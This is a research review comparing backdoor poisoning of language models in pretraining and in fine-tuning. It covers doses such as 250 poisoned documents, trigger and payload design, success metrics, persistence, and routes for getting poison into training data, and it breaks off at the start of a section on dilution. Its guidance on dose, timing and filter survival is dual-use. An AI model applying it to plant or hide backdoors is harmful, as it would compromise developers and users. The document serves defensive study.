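# Backdoors planted in pretraining and backdoors planted by fine-tuning: dose, persistence and internal traces

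## What a backdoor is and when it can be planted

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Language models learn from very large collections of text, and an attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding examples of it to that text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned "conditional instruction", under which a certain phrase makes the model do what the attacker chose. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else the model has learned, and not as a separate program in the model's files.

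Attackers can plant a backdoor at two main stages. They can poison the web text used in pretraining, or the smaller datasets that developers later use to fine-tune the model into an assistant. The two routes may differ in how much poisoned data they need, how long the backdoor lasts and what it looks like inside the model, and any differences would matter when deciding where to put a defence. Few experiments have changed only the training stage, so comparing the routes takes some care.

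In a harmless example of a backdoor, a model continues an English text in German when it meets a nonsense phrase of three Latin-looking words. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger sets off. To teach the model this link, an attacker supplies texts that are in English up to the phrase and in German after it. Each text is a poisoned document if it is used in pretraining and a poisoned example if it is used in fine-tuning. The number of these texts is the dose, and their share of the training data is the poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted this backdoor both through pretraining and through fine-tuning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

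Real attackers would want a backdoor that does more harm than switching to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied command-line agents, which are models whose output a computer executes. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch either kind of backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger phrase can read ten thousand answers and find nothing wrong.

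### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, unlike most developers, publishes its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data used in each training stage of the Olmo 3 model family.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, which for Olmo 3 came mostly from the web. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter "midtraining" stage, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by training on long documents. The task stays the same throughout, so the resulting model can continue text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

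Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. It raises the relative likelihood of the better answer while keeping the model close to a reference copy (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. For Olmo 3, a program compares mathematical results with a known solution, tests check code, and a second language model scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1. Safety training, which is any post-training meant to stop harmful behaviour, may use all three methods.

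The stages also differ in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives a pretraining rate for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives rates for the model's later stages.

| Stage | Data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (7B) | Learning rate for OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
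| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SFT | about 2.27 million examples | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL | about 105,000 prompts | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 37.5 billion tokens for post-training and 8 trillion for pretraining.

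### Who could tamper with the data

Anyone can write on the web, so anyone can try to poison pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of a training set an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. It starts from an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo training data, so that attacker could poison about 0.27% of the data.

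Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, object that Wikipedia is a small and untypical source, with only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, so they studied comment sections instead. They found comments on 3.4% of some 182,000 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Together, these rates mean that an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. An attack may still be feasible at that rate, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. However, the filters came from an open pipeline, and a company with stricter ones would let less through.

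In the attack that Hu and colleagues study, the outside attacker does not know the model's architecture or chat format, and cannot control the later training or when the poisoned data appears during training.

Post-training data is harder for outsiders to tamper with. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often check it by hand, and Hu and colleagues treat it as out of reach for ordinary web users. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might become one of the outside contractors, but add that the feasibility of this has been studied less. Outsiders could still have written some of the SFT prompts for the 7B Olmo 3, because about 83,000 of them came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. But Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write new answers to those prompts, so our attacker might have inserted the nonsense phrase but would not have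 written the German that is supposed to follow it. For DPO, they also took both answers in each pair from other models. In RL, the model being trained produces the text, so an attacker would have to tamper with the prompts, the reference answers, the tests or the grading model.

Developers who use other people's datasets or models are also exposed to any backdoors in them. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* warns that datasets and pretrained weights are often treated as black boxes. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause a user's machine to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone who holds the weights can plant a payload without any training, by editing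 fewer than ten neurons.

### Continued pretraining as a stand-in

Poisoning a real pretraining run is expensive. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole training effort cost $2.75 million. Many experimenters therefore mix poison into continued pretraining, which means training an existing checkpoint further to predict text.

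For their German-switch experiments in pretraining, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original run and continued for another 100 to 300 steps. Pythia's developers had released the training code and optimizer states (running statistics used to compute each update) along with the checkpoints, so the resumed run could follow the original closely.

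Souly and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with gibberish as the payload. In both settings, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, which is some evidence that the shortcut is a reasonable substitute for training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues are warier of shortcuts in general. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the well-known study of backdoors that outlast safety training, planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an already pretrained model, and Zhang and colleagues think that learning from scratch may go quite differently. Their own models are also an approximation, trained on about 5% of the full OLMo data. The agreement that Souly and colleagues found is weaker evidence about how long a backdoor lasts than about how it gets in, because a few hundred steps of dense poison differ greatly from 250 documents scattered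 over weeks of training.

### What changes along with the stage

Suppose two models learn the German switch, one in pretraining and one in fine-tuning, and after further training only the second still has it. Several other things usually change along with the training stage, so the stage may not explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is how much training follows. Poison from pretraining has to last through the rest of pretraining and then through SFT, DPO and RL, while a fine-tuned backdoor may go through one more round of training or none. The learning rate also differs, by a factor of 800 between the top and bottom of the table above. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a similar drop for a 7B model, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT to 1 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO. Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor takes more poisoned examples at a lower learning rate, but later training at a lower rate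 would probably also disturb an existing backdoor less.

Pretraining and fine-tuning also use different kinds of text. Pretraining documents are mostly web pages, whereas fine-tuning examples are chats, laid out in a template that marks who is speaking. If an attacker poisons web pages, the link between the phrase and German has to carry over into a template the attacker has never seen. Poisoned chats already use the template, so they avoid this problem.

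Pretraining also updates every weight, while fine-tuning often does not. LoRA, a popular method that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5-turbo uses a similar method, which would confine a backdoor to relatively few weights.

Whoever fine-tunes a model normally has the original version, and can compare the two or go back to it. If poison is scattered through pretraining, there may be no clean version to return to. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, but an early checkpoint from a poisoned run might only have been trained on less of the poison.

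Most comparisons between the two routes change several of these things at once, so it is seldom clear which difference produced a gap between a pretraining result and a fine-tuning result.

### How experimenters measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. German output is easy to count, but gibberish needs a cut-off, and the cut-offs vary. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as gibberish when its perplexity, a measure of how badly another model predicts the text, exceeds 100. Souly and colleagues look for perplexity that is more than 50 higher in a model's output with the trigger than in its output without it.

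A high ASR alone is not enough evidence of a backdoor, since a model that always wrote German would also score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more numbers for the German switch. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that stay in English when the prompt has no trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share when the prompt contains a similar but different phrase, and it shows whether the model has learned the specific trigger or reacts to any unusual Latin phrase.

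Hu and colleagues report their main results as Pass@32, the share of prompts on which the payload appears at least once in 32 samples. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a payload that does its damage the first time it runs, but it produces much larger numbers than an ordinary ASR. If every sample has the same independent chance *p* of showing the payload, Pass@32 equals 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A payload that appears in 1% of samples then gives a Pass@32 of about 28%, and one that appears in 10% gives about 97%.

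Some payloads cannot be measured when the attacker plants them. A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse anything, so it continues a harmful text with or without the trigger. The trigger makes no visible difference until later training teaches the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues therefore chose the German switch, since an unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage of training.

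Their pretraining experiments use gibberish and German as payloads while their main fine-tuning experiments use a jailbreak, so the payload is another difference between the stages. They partly address this by also planting the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning.

All these measures look only at the model's inputs and outputs. Other studies look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Each token has its own list of activations at every layer, with 2,048 numbers per list in the 1B model that *Dolma* (2024) describes. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. The 1B model has 256 of them, 16 in each of its 16 layers, and large models have thousands. The German switch depends on attention heads because the trigger phrase may appear many words before the token the model is about to pick, and the heads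 have to carry forward the information that it appeared. Researchers can compare activations with and without the trigger, or disable single heads and see whether the German stops.

### Installed, surviving, or only silent

Debates about backdoors tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether an attacker can install one, so that the phrase makes the model switch to German once the poisoned training ends. The second is whether the phrase still has this effect after all the later training. Souly and colleagues have strong results on installation but say they have not settled the second question for realistic post-training. If the phrase stops working, the third question is whether the later training erased the link between phrase and payload or left it in place and only suppressed its effect.

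A near-zero ASR is not enough to distinguish those last two. Hu and colleagues encountered a related problem when their poisoned models scored low directly after pretraining. The models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts, and the backdoor appeared once clean SFT taught it to them. Testing only after pretraining would have made the attack look like a failure.

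## How many poisoned documents it takes in pretraining

Researchers used to measure pretraining poison as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. By this measure, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more poison. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

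### The 72 training runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), and all were trained from scratch. The standard setting used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the 600M model and 260 billion for the 13B model. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

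Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

Model size and the amount of training data rise together in this design, so their effects could cancel out and produce a constant result. The researchers therefore also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, for a total of eight combinations of size and data. They used three doses and three random seeds for each combination, which gave 72 models.

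To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 openings of texts it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, well above the increase of 50 that they counted as success. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack never worked.

The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has published more detailed curves. With 500 documents, the four model sizes are hard to tell apart, and all end training with an increase of roughly 355 to 460. With 250 documents, the 600M model reaches only about 240, while the others reach 400 or more. If dilution weakened the poison, the 600M model should show the largest increase, because poison made up a larger share of its data than of any other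 model's.

The curves also show that the 7B and 13B models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2B model after 100 to 200, and the 600M model after 150 to 250. Souly and colleagues tried no dose between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a measured minimum, and the runs with 100 documents may have stopped just short of the threshold for the larger models. The two smaller models began to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half, the normal or double the amount of data.

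### The same dose as a share of the data

Poisoned documents in these runs averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the size of each training set gives the poisoning rate. The last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
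|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If the effect depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the 13B model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the effect of 250 on the 600M model. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon. Getting 155,000 documents onto the web and into a training set would take a much larger operation.

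### Rate and density in the Pythia runs

Gibberish is an unusual payload because it makes the model's output incoherent. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a more specific change of behaviour would follow the same pattern, so they used the German switch when they resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint.

One set of runs lasted 300 steps, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Each step updates the weights once using one batch, which for Pythia is 1,024 stretches of text, so the model trained on roughly 300 poisoned texts at the lowest rate and 15,000 at the highest. Runs with very different poisoning rates had similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned texts, even though the low-rate runs had by then processed far more clean text.

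They also varied how the poison was arranged. Poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison and came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of the batches made little difference, but the model needed somewhat more poisoned texts in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, though they have not tested this separately. Each batch produces one update however much poison it contains, so 512 poisoned texts go into a single update at 50% density but would be spread over five at 10%.

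Another of their experiments fits the idea. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into a run of 143,000 and trained each on entirely poisoned batches, with the learning rate held at the same low value. After four batches, all three had learned the German switch well. Those batches contained 4,096 poisoned texts, many times the 250 documents of the main experiment, but produced only four updates. The payload and learning rate also differ from the main experiment, so the comparison is loose. Still, the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference to how quickly it learned the backdoor.

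Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Pythia results:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, and the equation does not include the amount of clean data. If β counts fully poisoned batches, the unit that matches the experiment above, the equation gives a success rate of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well over the range they tested.

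An attacker who posts documents around the web would rarely get two into the same batch, so high density is a problem mostly in laboratory experiments. Very low density could also weaken the attack. In a fine-tuning experiment described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 500 poisoned examples had less effect as added clean data lowered their average below one per batch. With 1,500 examples, the effect did not decline, even at 0.48 per batch. The pretraining runs were probably much sparser. If the 13B model was trained with batches the size of Pythia's, only about one batch in 500 contained a poisoned document, yet the model still learned the backdoor.

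### Why the number might stay the same

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that more clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples. Since developers usually increase model size and data together, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Their results support the effect of model size better than the effect of dilution. The larger models started producing gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents, but a fourfold difference in clean data had almost no visible effect on the 600M and 2B models, so there may have been little dilution to offset.

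Dilution does reduce how much text models memorize. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating each up to 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The 8B model memorized more than the 1B model from the same number of repeats, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion in nearly all the tests.

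One possible reason clean data would weaken a model's memory of a biography and not a backdoor is that a biography resembles many other texts in the corpus, and learning those can disturb the memory. A rare trigger hardly occurs in clean text, so clean training does little to change what the model predicts after the trigger. All 250 documents also train the same simple behavior, while a biography contains many separate facts. This explanation is a guess, and it would not apply to a trigger made of ordinary words.

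Wei and colleagues also varied when the inserted text appeared. Their 1B models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. Souly and colleagues spread their 250 documents over the whole of each run. The same dose might have less effect if most of an attacker's documents came early in training.

If the offset explanation is right, the number of documents needed should stay constant only while model size and training data grow together. Many developers now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. The 7B Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter, whereas Souly and colleagues never went above about 40. In a model like Olmo 3, the extra data would dilute the poisoned documents without an increase in model size to offset it. Souly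 and colleagues' runs at half and double the Chinchilla ratio suggest that the effect would be small, but that fourfold range is weak evidence about a model trained on twenty times as much text per parameter as any of theirs.

### What theory can explain so far

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them a distance α in a particular direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik then work out how large α, the trigger's strength, must be for the attack to succeed at a given π.

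How much stronger a trigger must be to make up for a smaller share of poison depends on whether the model can learn new features. If the model can only draw a straight boundary, the poison pushes a triggered point towards the wrong class by an amount proportional to πα², where π is the share of poison and α is the strength of the trigger. Keeping that push constant as π shrinks requires α to grow as π^(−1/2). If the model can also learn a feature that responds to the trigger, the push is proportional to πα⁴, and α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). Cutting the share of poison to a hundredth then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times.

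Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of documents. It suggests why networks that learn features are easier to backdoor than older theory implied, but it does not imply a constant number. Between the 600M and 13B models, the share of poison falls by a factor of about 22. By their formula, the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. The derivation also assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in it. Their experiments use poison fractions of 1% and above.

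*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks. The proof does not carry over to language models, which have many more layers and learn a different task, but it shows that a backdoor does not always require a fixed share of the data.

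The poisoned share of the corpus does matter when the damage is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and found that the increase in the models' error on clean text followed a power law in the poisoning rate. An attacker therefore needs to poison a substantial part of the corpus to make a model worse at everything, but only a very small part to make it react to one phrase.

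### Harder payloads and larger models

Souly and colleagues tested two payloads, neither very harmful, and no model larger than 13B parameters. They measured success before any post-training. Anthropic notes that in earlier work, insecure code and ways around safety training were harder to plant than gibberish. It leaves open whether the pattern holds for such payloads or for larger models.

Hu and colleagues have come closest to testing a harmful payload. Their smallest dose was 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. After post-training, the 4B model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. Because they measured the finished agent, this result combines how well pretraining planted the backdoor with how well the backdoor survived post-training. It also comes from a single training run.

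It is unclear whether a dose should be counted in documents, tokens or updates, because neither Hu and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues varied the length of documents while keeping their number fixed. In Hu and colleagues' work, a dose of 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, so each document was only about 200 tokens long. Souly and colleagues used 250 longer documents with about as much text in total. Hu and colleagues therefore used ten times as many documents but nearly the same number of tokens, and their backdoor was much weaker.

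The threshold probably also depends on what the model has to learn. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning too. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern when fine-tuning plants a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool, but that backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 examples. If each task has a fixed threshold, a larger corpus would not protect defenders, but there is no reason to expect the threshold to be 250 for every task.

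Graf and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from pretraining. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how far the models' preferences shifted. There was no trigger, so this was not a backdoor. They kept the poisoning rate fixed while the data grew with the model, which allows comparisons between runs with similar amounts of poison but different rates.

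The 65M model trained on about 260,000 tokens of poison at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. The 709M model trained on about 284,000 tokens of poison at 0.001% and shifted by 11.1 points, so a tenfold difference in the rate hardly mattered when the amount of poison was about the same. The match was weaker between the 150M model, which shifted by 16 points after about 600,000 tokens of poison at 0.01%, and the 1.3B model, which shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000 at 0.001%. Overall, the amount of poison predicts the shift better than the rate does, but a lower rate may still weaken the effect somewhat.

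### Whether the documents would reach a training set

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle and that knowing the number 250 does not help attackers much, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. This is reasonable if the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text. If the model needs many separate updates, one long page might work less well than many short ones.

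The early evidence on attackers' access to training data concerned sources that many developers were known to use. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web domains. Some datasets consist of lists of links, so whoever owns a linked domain controls what the next person to download the dataset gets from it. An attacker might reach 0.27% of OLMo's data through Wikipedia. That is less than three times the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed, but about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13B model's data.

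Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections across the web and estimated a 0.13% chance per page of getting a document into the training set. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts to get *n* documents in, so 250 documents would take 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Allowing for a lower success rate, they put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting.

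Most attempts fail at the first step because few crawled pages have comments. On the pages that do, filtering causes most of the losses. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition removed 71% of the pages that carried an inserted comment. A check for English text then removed 60% of the remainder, and a quality classifier removed about half of what was left. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve their chances. Advertisements are another way to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages, because advertisements load only after the page opens in a browser.

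An attacker could well need more than 190,000 attempts, because the estimate counts every page with comments and only about 23% of those pages accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, and their comments survived at the same rate, 250 successes would take about 850,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they could not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would have stopped. But an attacker who knows which sites a developer prefers could need fewer attempts than one who picks pages at random.

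The two studies also used different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues inserted fluent questions and answers of about 38 words, while Souly and colleagues used much longer documents that were largely gibberish. A set of 250 of the short comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents, and nobody has shown that so little text would plant a backdoor. Filters that look for repetition, odd symbols and poor English would probably remove more of the comments if they were as long and as full of random characters as Souly and colleagues' documents.

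Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and gibberish backdoors are especially unlikely to survive this. When Graf and colleagues rephrased pages that had already passed the filters, the gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2% of them. A jailbreak backdoor lost its trigger in 93% of cases, though the harmful answers usually remained. False claims about brands, which have no trigger, survived in 65%. The researchers did not test the German switch, but a model told to paraphrase everything in good English would presumably remove most of the German.

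## How many poisoned examples it takes in fine-tuning, and whether timing matters

Fine-tuning datasets are so much smaller than pretraining corpora that a few dozen poisoned examples can make up several percent of the data. In an early estimate of the dose, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model from the T5 family treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. Other researchers later planted backdoors through fine-tuning data, but they often reported only the poisoning rate. According to Souly and colleagues, none of them tested how attack success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so their results could not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered.

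### The same dose among 1,000 and 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question and the trigger with a harmful answer. For each of these, they added a harmful question without the trigger, answered by a refusal, so that the model would keep refusing in ordinary use. The rest of the data was harmless questions and answers.

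The fine-tuning experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, with five runs per setting. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

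The researchers repeated the jailbreak experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains a model.

They also used the service to plant the German switch. The clean examples were general questions with short English answers. In the poisoned examples, the trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and at each size the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The range is wide partly because the researchers ran most settings only once or twice.

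### The fitted curve

Souly and colleagues searched for a simple equation that would fit the GPT-3.5-turbo results and arrived at this one:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the predicted success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller. As the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%.

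Solving the equation for b gives the dose needed for a chosen success rate:

b = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

The equation uses only the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so size has very little effect. For 80% success, it gives about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000, 35 at 10,000 and 37 at 100,000. If the curve held for a billion examples, far beyond anything in the experiment, it would give only 43.

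These doses are well below the 50 to 90 examples that the experiment needed. Rounding may partly explain the gap. The published equation gives the base of the exponent as 0.9, but a base of 0.94, which rounds to the same figure, would give doses of about 54 and 63. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data could change the equation. The curve is therefore good evidence that dataset size matters little, but a poor way to calculate an exact dose.

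Their equation for the Llama jailbreak has a similar form:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

The formula gives 17 poisoned examples for 50% success at n = 1,000 and 20 at n = 100,000. Its constants are also rough, because it cannot give a success rate above 86% and one of the Llama models reached 96%.

### The learning rate matters more than the clean data

OpenAI's service lets customers multiply its default learning rate. Souly and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for the German experiments above, then tried values from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The model needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. That is a 4.5-fold difference, whereas a hundredfold increase in data had barely changed the number needed. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

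A dose measured at one learning rate may therefore be wrong for another developer's training run. It may also be wrong for a later training stage, since developers usually run DPO and RL at much lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning. There is less evidence on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs at those stages. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, who had to poison at least about 5% of the human preference data used for reinforcement learning to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor. That threshold is a share of the data, so it is hard to compare with the counts from supervised fine-tuning.

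### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

An attacker may not control when the model trains on the poison. In pretraining, the timing seems to make little difference to how quickly a model learns a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned three Pythia checkpoints at the same learning rate, and all three learned the German switch about equally fast. When they repeated the test with the learning rate each checkpoint had in the original run, the number of batches needed stayed roughly the same, but results for the earliest checkpoint, which had a higher rate, varied more between runs.

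Right after the poisoning, the Pythia models also switched to German for some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon corrected most of this. Souly and colleagues see that as an advantage of poisoning early, because the backdoor becomes more specific and harder to notice. But poisoning early also leaves more time for later training to weaken the backdoor.

Halder and colleagues measured damage to a model's ordinary text prediction rather than a backdoor, and found that sensitivity to poison changed during pretraining. The Pythia result may therefore not hold for every kind of poisoning.

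In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered considerably. Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisoned examples and their matching refusals through the Llama data, or put them all at the start or all at the end. Shuffling worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well with at least 100 poisoned examples but failed with fewer. Putting them at the start mostly failed.

This seems to conflict with a statement in their appendix that 20 poisoned examples are enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, since poison at the start is described in the graph captions as "mostly ineffective". Both can be true if 20 early examples leave a weak backdoor, stronger than 20 late examples would leave but much weaker than a shuffled dose would. This reading is supported by the statement in the appendix that later clean training "does not completely remove" the backdoor. After 100,000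 clean examples, however, success was near zero regardless of how much poison the model had started with, so 20 examples do not reliably produce a working backdoor.

Shuffling may work better partly because it spreads the poison over more updates. Llama trained on batches of 32 examples, so 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fit into two batches when grouped together. Shuffled through a large dataset, the same 20 poisoned examples could contribute to almost 20 separate updates. This would fit the suspicion that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison. It cannot explain why poison placed at the start of training has a different effect from poison placed at the end, since it is equally concentrated in both cases.

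Souly and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because fine-tuning on harmless examples somehow moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. Poisoning late in fine-tuning did take fewer poisoned examples with a dataset of 1,000 examples than with one of 10,000, as expected under this explanation. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such resistance after far more clean training, but they received 1,024 poisoned texts in every batch, which could be enough to hide a modest change in the number needed.

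These runs kept the learning rate constant. When the researchers lowered it steadily during fine-tuning, as many developers do, poisoned examples placed at the end no longer worked because the updates had become too small. Poisoned examples shuffled throughout the dataset worked about as well as before. Shuffling is the most realistic case, since an attacker can seldom choose where an example ends up.

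### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor depends on the clean data, which in the results so far seemed to have almost no effect on whether an attacker can install one. They describe these cases in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a post accompanying the paper *Homeopathic Learning*.

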